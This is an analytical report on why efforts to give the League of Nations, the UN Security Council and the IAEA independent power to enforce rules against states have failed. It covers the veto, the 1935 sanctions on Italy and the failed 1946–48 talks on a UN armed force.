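# Attempts to give international bodies independent enforcement power, and why they failed

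## What it takes for an international body to enforce a rule

International organisations write many rules for states, and some employ inspectors to check compliance, but hardly any can make a state obey. Enforcement power is the ability to make a state comply with a rule, or to penalise it for breaking one, against its will. Enforcement is independent when the accused state cannot block it and other states do not have to consent to it in each case.

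Governments have considered giving an international body independent enforcement power several times since 1919, first when they founded the League of Nations after the First World War. They considered it again after the Second, when they discussed a United Nations (UN) armed force and international control of atomic energy. The question also came up with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. Almost every time, governments stopped short of granting that power. Since 2023, proposals for an international authority over artificial intelligence have raised the question again.

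### Four steps, and a test for each

Enforcing a rule against a state takes four steps: finding the facts, deciding that they amount to a breach, ordering a penalty, and carrying out the order. Within a country, police, courts and bailiffs divide this work, but one government pays them all, and a suspect can seldom end a case by refusing to cooperate. Among states, each step may be the responsibility of a different body, and some steps may have no body responsible for them.

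| Step | Test of independence |
|---|---|
| Finding the facts | Does the body have its own information, or only what governments choose to give it? |
| Deciding that a state broke the rule | Can the body decide without the accused state's consent? |
| Ordering a penalty | Does the order bind the members, or merely advise them? |
| Carrying the penalty out | Does the body have its own money or force? |

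This report uses these four questions to compare every later design, from the League to the machine-run schemes of the 2020s. The answers are rarely a clear yes or no. A case has to get through all four steps, so a good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. A hypothetical body that succeeds at each step four times in five would complete all four only about two times in five (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The steps also affect each other. For example, a government that wants to vote against a penalty for other reasons can use a weak finding of fact as an excuse.

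### How the UN divides the powers

The Charter of the United Nations, its 1945 founding treaty, divides the work mainly between two organs. The General Assembly seats every member state, with one vote each. The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

The Security Council holds the stronger powers, and on paper it fully passes the third test. It may investigate any dispute that could endanger peace (Article 34). Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). It can then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and diplomatic relations (Article 41), and take military action if it considers those measures inadequate (Article 42).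 Members agree in Article 25 to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions, and Article 103 places their Charter obligations above those in any other treaty. A state cannot avoid enforcement by claiming that the matter is domestic, because Article 2 exempts Chapter VII enforcement from the general ban on UN intervention in domestic affairs.

The Security Council can use its powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter only when it finds a danger to peace, and a state can break a treaty without the Council finding one. The Council is a group of governments making a political judgement, and the Charter doesn't oblige it to act on every breach or to send investigators before it acts. The UN's court, the International Court of Justice, gives legal verdicts. But if the losing state ignores a judgment, Article 94 sends the winner to the Security Council, which may take measures "if it deems necessary".

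The UN General Assembly can discuss and make recommendations on almost anything, but it must refer a question that needs action to the Security Council (Article 11 of the UN Charter). It must also refrain from making recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling, unless the Council asks for them (Article 12). Its recommendations on peace and security need two thirds of the members present and voting. Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, points out in *Living with the Veto* (2026) that the Assembly has set up fact-finding missions and commissions of inquiry but cannot impose binding obligations on states in the way the Council can.

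The General Assembly's strongest power is over money. It approves the UN budget and sets each member's share, and a member that falls two full years behind on its dues loses its Assembly vote unless the Assembly excuses it. This gives the UN a claim on its members' money, but that is weaker than having its own income, because the dues come from the same governments it is supposed to police.

### The veto

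A UN Security Council decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine of fifteen votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it. The major powers made this veto a condition of founding the UN.

A draft can fail because it is vetoed or because it gets too few votes. Arab News' *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions* reports that both happened at a sitting in October 2026. Russia vetoed a US draft that would have ended the UN's peacekeeping mission in the disputed territory. A Russian draft to extend the mission then received three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. It fell six votes short of the minimum, so the United States did not need its veto to block it, despite what the headline suggests.

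A permanent member's abstention, unlike its veto, does not by itself block a resolution. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a commentary on Council procedure, concludes from past practice and a 1971 opinion of the International Court that a resolution can pass without a yes vote from any permanent member if enough elected members support it.

Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on some Security Council decisions. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), the rule covers decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under one paragraph on regional settlement. It doesn't cover Chapter VII, which provides for penalties, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself or a friend. The Council is therefore independent of an accused state only if that state has neither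 a permanent seat nor a protector who holds one.

According to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), permanent members of the Security Council had cast 320 vetoes by 7 April 2026, blocking 265 proposals. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 22 and France 18; the United Kingdom and France have cast none since 1990. Sixty of the vetoes concerned applications for UN membership rather than enforcement. But the totals omit drafts that sponsors dropped because they expected a veto, so they probably understate the veto's effect. The number of sanctions regimes may be a better indication. According to *Living with the Veto*, the Council imposed them on only two targets during the Cold War, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa.

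Any permanent member can also block an attempt to abolish the veto, because under Article 108 an amendment to the Charter takes effect only if all five ratify it. Since 2022 the General Assembly has instead called a debate within ten working days of each veto, unless it is already meeting in emergency session on the same situation. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports one such debate on 1 October 2026. These debates put some political pressure on members that use the veto, but they do not revive the vetoed draft. Every permanent member that has used the veto since 2022 has chosen to speak, though no rule requires it.

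### Verifying, authorising and enforcing

People use the word "enforcement" loosely for three activities that call for very different powers.

Verification, which means checking whether a state keeps an agreement, comes before enforcement and is not itself enforcement. The Statute of the IAEA gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that fall under safeguards, the agency's accounting, inspection and monitoring measures. The penalties in the same article are weak by comparison. The agency's Board of Governors may cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment supplied by the agency or its members. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference may suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. These penalties might hurt a state that depends on foreign reactor fuel, but a state that has built its plant with its own uranium and machines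 would lose very little. For such a state, the Board's real recourse is to report to the Security Council.

When the Security Council authorises force, it gives other states legal permission to act. The Charter's drafters wanted states to go further and promise named forces to the Council in advance, under Article 43. The United Nations' own record of practice shows that no such agreement was in operation when the Council dropped the item from its agenda list in 1997. Levin (2024) explains in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* that a system of volunteers took the place of these agreements. The Council has authorised coalitions to wage war in this way over Korea, Kuwait and Libya. Participating states or regional organisations keep command of the troops, and the UN has to negotiate contributions anew for every mission. A recent formula in the resolutions authorises "Member States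 that have notified the Secretary-General of their participation", which leaves governments to name themselves. If none volunteers, the permission goes unused and no state has broken a promise. A minority of scholars argue that these coalitions fight under the right of collective self-defence and do not draw on the Council's authority at all. Most reject that view, but the Council does contribute little beyond the permission.

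Sanctions fall between permission and direct action. The Security Council can order members to impose them, and a member that ignores the order violates the Charter. But the members' own customs officers and banks have to enforce the sanctions, often at the expense of the members' own trade. Article 50 gives a country that suffers from sanctions against its neighbour a right to "consult the Security Council", but no right to compensation.

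An international body fully enforces a rule when it imposes the penalty with means it already controls. UN peacekeepers do not meet this definition. They generally deploy with the consent of the states concerned and do not use offensive force, and their contingents belong to the governments that volunteered them.

### An invented case: the hidden weapons plant

Ruritania, an imaginary state, has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, so it has promised not to acquire any and has accepted IAEA safeguards. It then builds an undeclared plant in a tunnel under a mountain to enrich uranium for bombs.

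Ordinary inspection starts from what a state declares. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the agency's task as verifying that the declarations are both correct and complete. Completeness is harder to verify, because the tunnel is not on any list. If satellite images arouse suspicion and the agency asks to visit, Ruritania can refuse. The inspectors cannot force their way in, so a single refusal by the accused state stops the investigation.

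A government that refuses to cooperate with inspectors does not halt the case, because the IAEA Board can treat the refusal as a breach in its own right. For example, the Board held that Iran's many failures to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities constituted non-compliance. In a further resolution a year later, the Board still regretted that Iran had withheld the information and access it had requested (IAEA, 2026). Such a finding establishes that a government is obstructing inspectors, but not what it is hiding.

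*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes how a finding passes from the inspectors to the deputy director general for safeguards, then to the director general, and finally to the 35-state Board. Ruritania can protest and lobby, but no state has a veto on the Board, so it cannot block the finding alone at this step. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna centre for research on disarmament, notes that the Board must report non-compliance to the Security Council and the Assembly, and counted six cases up to 2022. The Board can, however, choose when to report. The UK government (2025) told the Board that the June 2025 resolution finding Iran in non-compliance deferred the timing and content of the report. The report went to the Council only after another vote, in September 2026.

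The case then reaches the Council. Fourteen members vote for an embargo, but the fifteenth, a permanent member that buys gas from Ruritania, vetoes it. The veto cannot be appealed. The Assembly may debate the case and recommend that states stop trading with Ruritania, but its recommendation is not binding, so only the states that already wanted to stop will do so.

Suppose instead that the patron abstains and the embargo passes. Every member must now apply it, but a neighbour that earns well from the border trade stops searching lorries. If the Council then authorises an attack on the tunnel, it needs a state that has suitable aircraft and is willing to use them. If only one state has them, it can prevent the attack as effectively as a veto would by refusing to take part, without having to cast a vote.

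Two votes on Iran in September 2026 show how much depends on the voting rule. On 9 September the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against and were outvoted (The Express Tribune, 2026). Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a US draft in the Security Council to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran. The vote was eleven in favour and two against, with two abstentions (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but the vetoed draft had the support of 73 per cent of those voting or abstaining, compared with 68 per cent for the Board's decision.

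## The League of Nations and the bargain in the UN Charter, 1919–1945

### The French plan for an international force

France wanted the League of Nations to command an army. French planners drafted a scheme in June 1918, when German troops still held a large part of northern France. The scheme's headings, listed in the Spectator's *The League of Nations* (1928), included international forces, national contingents, a permanent staff and a commander-in-chief. In February 1919 Léon Bourgeois, a former prime minister, took the idea to the commission in Paris that was writing the League's founding treaty, the Covenant. US President Woodrow Wilson chaired the commission. Britain sent Lord Robert Cecil and Jan Smuts, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Reuters' *Proposed International Force* (1919) reported that Bourgeois wanted the troops stationed in France "as the strategic centre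 of Europe".

France wanted international inspection as well as a military force. Florence Wilson, in *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace*, records a French amendment that would have put troops and armaments under international control and set out how to maintain a permanent international force. Another called for a permanent organisation to plan military measures and make them "immediately operative in all cases of emergency". The other delegations rejected both amendments. France had to settle for Article 9, which created a commission of military experts that could advise the League's Council but not initiate action.

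Britain and the United States refused partly on constitutional grounds. President Wilson told the commission that Americans already attacked the League because they feared foreigners would control US troops, and that the US Constitution did not allow such control. Cecil objected for the same reason. In a later debate about seats on the Council, he said that the League should not be able to order a state's soldiers about "without the consent of that State". The French replied that without a force the League was only a philosophical treatise.

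According to *Formal commission is established on the League of Nations*, the British and Americans also suspected that France's real aim was a permanent armed coalition against Germany. France might have eased that suspicion by offering to base the force elsewhere. The constitutional objection was harder to meet because it applied to any force that could go to war without the approval of Congress or Parliament.

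### Automatic sanctions, on paper

The League of Nations Covenant relied mainly on economic pressure. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of its promises to try peaceful settlement first thereby committed an act of war against all the others. The other members undertook to cut off its trade, its finance and its people's contacts with theirs "immediately", and to support one another to reduce the resulting losses. On paper this was automatic enforcement, meaning that the penalty took effect under a preset rule, without a vote or other new political decision. The Covenant was much weaker on military force, since the Council could only "recommend" what each government should contribute.

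Article 16 covered resort to war and little else. France wanted it to also cover the limits on armaments in Article 8, but Britain opposed this. A state that exceeded its limit would therefore have faced no embargo. Other members would also have had trouble proving the excess, because Article 8 obliged governments only to exchange "full and frank information" about their forces.

The Council normally needed unanimity. When it reported on a dispute, the parties' votes did not count, so an accused state could not block a unanimous report, but any other Council member could. The Greek delegate suggested making decisions binding if four of the five great powers and three of the four smaller members agreed. That would have allowed the Council to overrule a great power. As Florence Wilson recounts, the British and American delegates did not want majority decisions to bind anyone. The final text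 left members free to act as they saw fit if the Council was divided, and Bourgeois complained that the whole idea of obligation had disappeared.

The US Senate then refused to approve the treaty, and the United States never joined the League. Members that imposed an embargo now risked losing trade to American firms, or quarrelling with Washington if they tried to stop American ships. In October 1921 the League's Assembly adopted resolutions on how to apply Article 16. *Economic Sanctions*, an article in New Zealand's *Evening Post*, reprinted them in December 1935. Under the fourth, each member was to "decide for itself whether a breach of the Covenant has been committed". Under the same resolution, a member that neglected its duties would break the treaty, but those duties did not apply if its government found no breach.

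The other resolutions replaced the immediate break with a gradual one. The Council would give its opinion with reasons, recommend a starting date and propose a joint plan. Some states could delay their part if that helped the common plan or reduced their losses. States were to cut off food to civilians only after other measures had clearly proved inadequate. There was a reasonable case for this flexibility, since a total embargo can hurt a small neighbour more than its target, but sanctions now depended on a fresh decision by every government.

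### Two attempts to strengthen the League

The Geneva Protocol of 1924 tried to remove some of that discretion. It would have required states to submit disputes to arbitration or another peaceful procedure. A state that refused and went to war would have been presumed the aggressor unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise, so no single Council member could have blocked the finding. Governments could also have told the Council in advance which forces they could send, an early version of the idea behind Article 43 of the UN Charter. A new British government rejected the Protocol in March 1925, partly because the Royal Navy would have had to do much of the enforcement, and it never took effect.

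In February 1932 the French war minister, André Tardieu, brought a more ambitious plan to the disarmament conference in Geneva. It would have let states keep heavy bombers and certain other powerful weapons only if they agreed to place them at the League's disposal, and it would have given the League an international police force. Britain and the United States still did not want such a force, and Germany demanded equality in arms first. The conference did not adopt the plan, and Germany withdrew from the conference and the League in October 1933.

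### The sanctions on Italy, 1935–1936

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League, on 3 October 1935. Four days later every other Council member agreed that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. Italy held a permanent seat on the Council, but its objection could not block the finding. About fifty governments accepted the finding in the Assembly.

The difficulty was the choice of penalties. Governments banned arms sales, loans and credits to Italy, as well as imports of Italian goods. They also stopped exporting rubber, tin, nickel and several other materials to Italy. The main economic measures took effect on 18 November. The export ban covered aluminium, although, as Winston Churchill later pointed out, Italy already produced more than it needed. The ban did not cover oil, coal or steel, and Britain and France kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

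Officially, the League left out oil because its members did not control the supply. American companies could have replaced what members withheld, and President Franklin Roosevelt had no legal power to ban ordinary oil exports, though his government urged companies to hold back. But Britain and France had other motives. Benito Mussolini, Italy's dictator, signaled that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. The British feared losing ships in the Mediterranean, and the French wanted Italy as an ally against Germany. In December the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Italy a large part of Ethiopia. The press revealed the plan, and Hoare resigned, but the League again put off a decision on oil.

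In February 1936 a League committee of experts estimated that a universal oil embargo would take effect in about three and a half months. An embargo that began with the other sanctions in November would therefore have taken effect by early March, two months before Italian troops entered Addis Ababa. The estimate depended on the United States at least holding its exports to their earlier level, so it does not prove that the League could have saved Ethiopia, but it suggests that an oil embargo was worth trying. League members never imposed one, and they lifted the other sanctions in July, after Italy had annexed the country.

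The League had established the facts and identified the aggressor in this case. It failed because its members were willing to do too little in response. A binding order might have helped with reluctant small states, but Britain and France, the governments holding back, would have had to vote for it.

### National contingents instead of a standing force

Planners in the Second World War concluded that a new organisation needed the United States and the Soviet Union as members and armed forces it could use. At Dumbarton Oaks in Washington, where the great powers met from August to October 1944, they disagreed about who should own those forces. The Soviet Union proposed an international air force, and China also favoured one. The British and Americans preferred national units that governments would promise in advance and provide when the Security Council asked for them. British planners thought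 a truly international army would require a world state. The Americans also had to consider Congress, which was no more willing than in 1919 to let foreigners send US troops to war.

The British and American view prevailed, but part of the Soviet idea survived in Article 45 of the Charter, which requires members to keep national air-force units immediately available for joint action. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which completed the Charter, Australia objected that this left out armies and navies. According to Levin, the British delegate answered that the wording merely stressed how fast aircraft could respond, and the Americans added that Article 43 agreements could put other forces on standby too. Australia withdrew its objection on condition that the committee's report recorded these interpretations.

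### How the great powers obtained the veto

The delegates at Dumbarton Oaks did not agree on how the Security Council would vote. The Soviet Union insisted that a great power should keep its veto even in a dispute to which it was a party, while Britain and the United States wanted parties to abstain. Roosevelt proposed a compromise, which Stalin and Churchill accepted at Yalta in February 1945. Any seven of the Council's original eleven members could decide a procedural question, but other decisions needed seven votes including those of all five permanent members. Under the compromise, Article 27 of the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on enforcement.

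Delegates from smaller states attacked this formula at San Francisco. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, accepted that the great powers would not give up their veto over the use of force, but he objected to letting any one of them block the Council from investigating or mediating a dispute between other states. Smaller states sent the great powers a list of 23 questions about how the veto would work. The Soviet Union also claimed a veto over whether the Council could even discuss a dispute, and dropped the claim only after an American envoy appealed to Stalin.

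The four governments that had invited the others to San Francisco replied in a joint statement on 7 June, which France endorsed. They argued that an investigation could begin a chain of events that ended in enforcement, so the veto had to apply from the investigation onward. They also said that the permanent members would carry the main burden of keeping the peace and could not be expected to act on a decision they had opposed. They pointed out that the new rule was less restrictive than the League's, under which almost any Council member could prevent a decision. The five permanent members would still need two other members' votes to pass a decision.

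The chain-of-events argument was the weakest of these, because the Council can stop after an investigation, and a permanent member could still have vetoed any later penalty. The argument about burdens was stronger. A vote by small states to attack the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant another world war, which those states could not have fought.

The great powers also threatened that there would be no Charter without the veto. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the others that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy in front of them. The threat was believable because delegates had seen what happened to the League when the United States stayed out, and Soviet support was no more certain. Australia's amendment to free peaceful settlement from the veto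 failed by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions. A year later the US government itself, through Bernard Baruch, asked the other powers to give up the veto over penalties for violating atomic controls.

### How the UN force was supposed to work

Articles 43 to 47 of the Charter set out how the Security Council would get the means for military action under Article 42. Under Article 43, members promise to make forces, assistance and facilities, including rights of passage, available to the Council "on its call". But the promise takes effect through special agreements, which fix the numbers and types of troops, their readiness and their general location. The Council must start the negotiations, and each state must ratify its agreement under its own constitution. This would give the Council much more than the League's power to recommend, because a government would consent once, when it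 ratified, and would then owe the forces whenever the Council called for them within the agreed terms.

Canada secured a concession for states outside the Council. Under Article 44, the Council must invite such a state to take part, if the state wishes, in decisions about the use of its own troops. According to the United Nations' account of the drafting, this includes a vote, and the Dutch delegate described the principle as "no military action without representation". Cecil had demanded more in 1919, when he spoke of consent. Under Article 44, the invited state has only one vote among many, and it joins after the Council has decided to use force.

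Articles 46 and 47 set up a Military Staff Committee to help the Council plan operations and direct the forces strategically. It consists of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives. The Philippines, with Mexico's support, wanted every member's chief of staff to sit on it, but the drafting committee preferred a small group that could make decisions. The Charter leaves command of the troops in the field to be "worked out subsequently".

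Until the agreements come into force, Article 106 requires the five permanent members to consult one another, and other members where necessary, about joint action on the UN's behalf. This stopgap therefore also depended on the great powers agreeing.

The UN Charter improved on the League in almost every respect, but it gave the five permanent members a veto over enforcement action, a protection Italy lacked when the League imposed sanctions on it in 1935.

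| Step | League, after the 1921 resolutions | Charter, as drafted in 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | Council inquiry and information from governments | Council investigation, subject to the veto |
| Deciding on a breach | Each member judges for itself | The Council determines a threat or breach of the peace for all members |
| Ordering a penalty | Council recommends a plan for sanctions and contributions of force | Council can order both sanctions and force |
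| Carrying it out | Members' own customs officers, banks and troops | Members apply sanctions and supply troops under Article 43 agreements |

States might also have had to give up some freedom to fight on their own. Levin notes that the right of self-defence under Article 51 lasts only until the Council has taken the necessary measures. A Council with troops on call could take such measures more often, leaving states fewer occasions to fight lawfully without it.

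### The US Senate's conditions

The Senate approved the Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to two. President Harry Truman had promised to ask both houses of Congress to approve any Article 43 agreement, which reassured senators who feared he might commit troops on his own authority. Congress wrote that condition into law in the United Nations Participation Act of December 1945.

The act gave the president standing authority to apply economic sanctions that the Security Council ordered. The League had urged its members in 1921 to pass such laws before a crisis. The act also required Congress to approve each troop agreement by legislation, which needs a simple majority in both houses instead of the two-thirds Senate vote for a treaty. Once Congress had approved an agreement, the president could provide the listed forces for action under Article 42 without asking again, but the act did not authorise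 him to provide more. Senator Burton Wheeler wanted Congress to authorise every use separately, but the Senate rejected his amendment by a large majority.

Congress had accepted in principle that US troops could fight on the Security Council's call without a separate vote in Washington, a considerable change from 1919. The president could limit the risk by instructing his delegate to veto any call he disliked. Congress also kept control over how many troops the United States would promise, and no agreement to supply them ever came before it.

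## The talks on a UN armed force, 1946–1948

On 16 February 1946 the Security Council asked the Military Staff Committee to study Article 43 from a military point of view and to report "in due course". The Committee, made up of officers from the five permanent members, had made no recommendations by December, when the General Assembly urged the Council to hurry. The Council then gave the Committee until 30 April 1947 to submit at least the basic principles on which governments would organise the force.

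The Committee submitted 41 draft articles by the deadline. The United Nations' *Article 43*, an official record of practice under that article of the Charter, reproduces them with each delegation's position. All five delegations accepted 25 articles. The Soviet Union accepted two more, on how to set the force's overall strength, on condition that the others adopted its view of what each power should contribute. The delegations disagreed about the remaining 14.

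The number of agreed articles makes the talks look more successful than they were. Several of those articles restated the Charter or covered matters that nobody would dispute, such as the need for well-trained troops. The disputed articles covered what each power would contribute, where the troops would be stationed until they were called on, and when they would withdraw.

### National troops under national officers

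Even the agreed articles would not have given the UN an army of its own. Members would have contributed ordinary units of their national forces, which would have stayed under the exclusive command of their own governments until the Council called on them (draft Article 36). Only the Council could have sent these units into action (draft Article 18), so the General Assembly could not have used them.

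Once called up, the troops would have come under the Council's "control" (*autorité* in the French version, a word for subordination in the Russian). The Military Staff Committee would have directed strategy. But each government would have appointed the commander of its own contingent, and the contingent would have kept its national discipline and regulations. Draft Article 40 entitled these commanders to "communicate directly with the authorities of their own country on all matters".

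If a government voted for an operation and later regretted it, its general would hear of this directly from his capital. He would also depend on his government for replacements, spare parts and ammunition, because draft Articles 29 and 30 made each contributor responsible for supplying its own troops. A government that ordered him to halt would break its agreement with the Council, but nothing in the draft allowed the Committee to replace him with a more willing officer.

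The draft had some basis in experience, since the Allies had fought the Second World War under fairly similar arrangements. But the Allied governments had all wanted to defeat the same enemies. A UN operation against a state friendly with several governments would have had much less shared purpose behind it. Governments would have kept physical control of their troops, whatever the Council's legal claim on them.

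### Equal or comparable contributions

All five delegations agreed in draft Article 10 that the permanent members would at first supply most of the force. The talks broke down over draft Article 11, which was meant to set out how those members would divide the contributions among themselves.

The United States, Britain, France and China proposed "comparable" contributions. Each power would provide roughly the same overall strength, but the mix of land, sea and air units could vary widely according to what each had. The Soviet Union wanted the contributions to be equal in composition as well as in total strength. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, defended this rule in a speech on 6 June 1947 (UN Security Council, *Hundred and thirty-ninth meeting*, 1947). He argued that the Charter gave the five powers equal rights and a shared responsibility for peace, so none of them should have a privileged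 position in the force. Geib (1974), in *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping*, quotes his warning that UN troops might otherwise serve the interests of individual powerful states.

Gromyko had a point. If each power had contributed the forces it was strongest in, the United States and Britain would probably have supplied most of the ships and long-range aircraft, and the Soviet Union mainly soldiers. The Western powers would then have controlled the means of moving the force around the world.

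But strict equality could have made the force tiny. If China could spare only one cruiser, for example, the other four powers would also have contributed only one each. No one could have pressed China to build more, because all five delegations had agreed in draft Article 13 that no member should be urged to enlarge its forces for the UN's sake. The Soviet text let the Council make exceptions when a permanent member asked for one, but the Soviet Union could presumably have vetoed any of them.

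The Soviet Union certainly wanted a small force, but Geib reports that scholars disagree about whether this was its main reason for choosing the equality rule. Soviet delegates argued that Germany, the only likely aggressor, was already defeated and under Allied control. The Americans wanted a mobile force "able to strike quickly" anywhere in the world.

On 25 June 1947 the Council asked the Committee for a provisional estimate of the force's size. The Committee replied on 30 June, but some delegations had not yet decided. The UN Military Staff Committee's *Letter dated 2 July 1948* (1948) records that every delegation had submitted an estimate by 31 July. The approximate American and Soviet figures below come from Geib, who took them from a 1957 book by William Frye.

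| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 300,000 | 125,000 |
| Bombers | 1,250 | 600 |
| Fighters | 2,250 | 300 |
| Cruisers | 15 | 5–6 |
| Destroyers | 84 | 24 |

The Americans also wanted three battleships, six aircraft carriers and 90 submarines. Geib lists none of these in the Soviet estimate. A force without carriers would have struggled to fight far from friendly airfields. The widest gap in the table is in fighters, where the American figure is seven and a half times the Soviet one.

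Britain, France and China also favoured a smaller force than the Americans did. According to one interpretation that Geib cites, they could not afford to contribute much. Only the United States wanted a large force, although three of the other four powers agreed with it on the principle of comparable contributions.

### Bases, stationing and withdrawal

The United States, Britain and China wanted every Article 43 agreement to include a general guarantee that UN forces could cross members' territory and use whatever available bases they needed. France preferred each agreement to list particular bases, with further agreements to add others if an operation required them. The Soviet Union would promise no bases and would grant rights of passage only through specific agreements with the state concerned.

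The military argument for a general guarantee was that a force might arrive too late if it had to negotiate its route after a war had started. Gromyko replied that Article 43 mentions assistance, facilities and rights of passage, but not bases. He was right about the wording, although "facilities" could easily include bases. His political objection was that bases affect a state's sovereignty and that powerful countries would use them to put pressure on their hosts. The Soviet government was already complaining that American and British troops had stayed in other UN members' territory after the Second World War.

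The same worry lay behind the dispute over where to station the troops. The United States, Britain and China wanted each contributor to station its contingent wherever it chose, provided it had a legal right to be there. This suited countries with garrisons and naval stations overseas. The Soviet Union wanted contingents to stay within their own country's borders, with an exception for former enemy territory that suited it because it had an army in occupied Germany. The Soviet Union also rejected draft Article 34, under which members would have notified the Council of any troop movement likely to affect a contingent's availability.

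The four other powers proposed that troops return to their agreed locations "as soon as possible" after completing their task, with the Council fixing the dates. The Soviet Union wanted them back in their own countries within 30 to 90 days unless the Council decided otherwise. Gromyko told the Council that the vaguer wording would serve "as a pretext for the continuous presence of foreign troops". Soviet forces had overstayed in Iran after the war, and Iran's complaint was one of the first cases to come before the Council.

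The two texts would have given the veto opposite effects. Under the Western text, the Council would have fixed the withdrawal dates, so a permanent member could have delayed a withdrawal by vetoing every date proposed. Under the Soviet text, the troops would have left unless the Council voted to keep them, so a permanent member could have forced a withdrawal by vetoing any extension. This difference mattered a great deal to a permanent member that expected to be in the minority, because it could veto an operation at the start, but the Western text gave it no sure way of ending one it had approved.

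The Soviet deadline for withdrawing troops ran only from the end of their task. This weakens an objection the Western powers could raise, that a deadline would encourage an aggressor to wait until the troops had gone. Neither draft settled who would decide that the task was over.

### The debate ends at draft Article 11

The Council opened its debate on 4 June 1947 at the request of the United States. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and thirty-eighth meeting* (1947) shows how suspicious the delegations had become. Gromyko questioned why the agenda listed the American letter of request as well as the Committee's report, and the American delegate, Herschel Johnson, felt obliged to assure him that the letter had no hidden purpose.

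The Council considered the agreed articles first, and by the end of June it had adopted all 25, subject to a final decision on the whole report. It then turned to draft Article 11. It requested estimates of the force's size and asked the Committee what an "initial" contribution meant. The Committee answered on 7 July, but the two sides still disagreed. On 15 July the Council adjourned the discussion. It never examined the other 13 disputed articles or the two that the Soviet Union had accepted conditionally, and it did not return to the report.

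Meanwhile the Committee tried to agree on the size of the force. It told a sub-committee to hold informal talks on the rival estimates, but the Soviet Union had accepted the articles on overall strength only on condition that the others accepted equal contributions. The officers therefore could not settle the size until their governments settled draft Article 11, and the Council had stopped trying to do so. Gromyko had told the Council in June 1947 that the matter was "not so much a technical question as a political one", and another year of staff work did not resolve it. Geib dates the final failure of the talks to August 1948.

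### How much the Cold War explains

Geib attributes the failure of the talks to rising Cold War tensions, and the timing fits. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Condit, 1996), an official history of the US military leadership, dates a new direction in American foreign policy to mid-1947, when the Council was debating the force. By then the US government had concluded that it could not manage world affairs jointly with the Soviet Union.

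Timing alone proves little, however, because the Cold War has no clear starting date. Schnabel (1996), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, an earlier volume of the same history, finds clear signs of opposing interests before the Second World War ended. Almost any failure between 1945 and 1948 would therefore coincide with some stage of the conflict.

Of the Security Council's eleven members in June 1947, only Poland was a Soviet ally. An operation needed seven votes, which the United States could usually get. The Soviet Union could reasonably expect that any UN force would act for purposes that Washington approved, so it wanted the force to be small, with its troops based in their own countries, and to leave quickly when its work was done. It would have had much less reason to insist on these limits if it had trusted the majority.

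But the delegations did not divide neatly into two blocs. On nine of the 14 disputed articles, the Soviet Union stood alone against the other four. On two, the articles on bases and on stationing, France had a position of its own. The remaining three produced some odd alliances:

- China and France wanted members to be able to take their troops back for self-defence or in a national emergency. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refused to accept this.
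- France sided with the Soviet Union on how to help a contributor that could not supply its own troops.
- Britain and France wanted to provide for separate land, sea and air commanders under a supreme commander. The United States, the Soviet Union and China preferred a simpler text.

The French and Chinese demand was the most serious of the three. France was fighting in Indochina and China's government was fighting a civil war, so both needed their troops for their own wars. Under their text, a government could have declared an emergency just when the Council needed its contingent. The condition that it resume its obligations "within the shortest possible space of time" would not have helped much in the middle of an operation. This dispute had little to do with the Soviet Union, and reluctance to part with troops would have caused problems for the force even if Moscow and Washington had been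 on good terms.

The failure of a much smaller proposal also suggests that the Cold War was not the only cause. In 1948 Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General, suggested a guard of 1,000 to 5,000 men to protect UN missions and help supervise plebiscites. The Soviet delegate attacked it as an illegal army that bypassed the Council. But Lie later wrote that other governments also had doubts, partly because many found an internationally recruited police force too radical. They eventually accepted an unarmed field service that handled communications and transport.

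Governments still did not conclude any agreements after the Cold War ended, although a UN Secretary-General called for them again in 1992. The Soviet-American quarrel explains why the talks broke down over these particular articles in 1947, but not why no government has signed an agreement since.

### What the veto had already decided

Another explanation is that the force was already of little use when the officers began designing it, because the veto meant the Council could never lawfully send it against a permanent member without that member's consent. Geib cites the political scientist Inis Claude for the view that the Charter ruled out using the UN against a major power.

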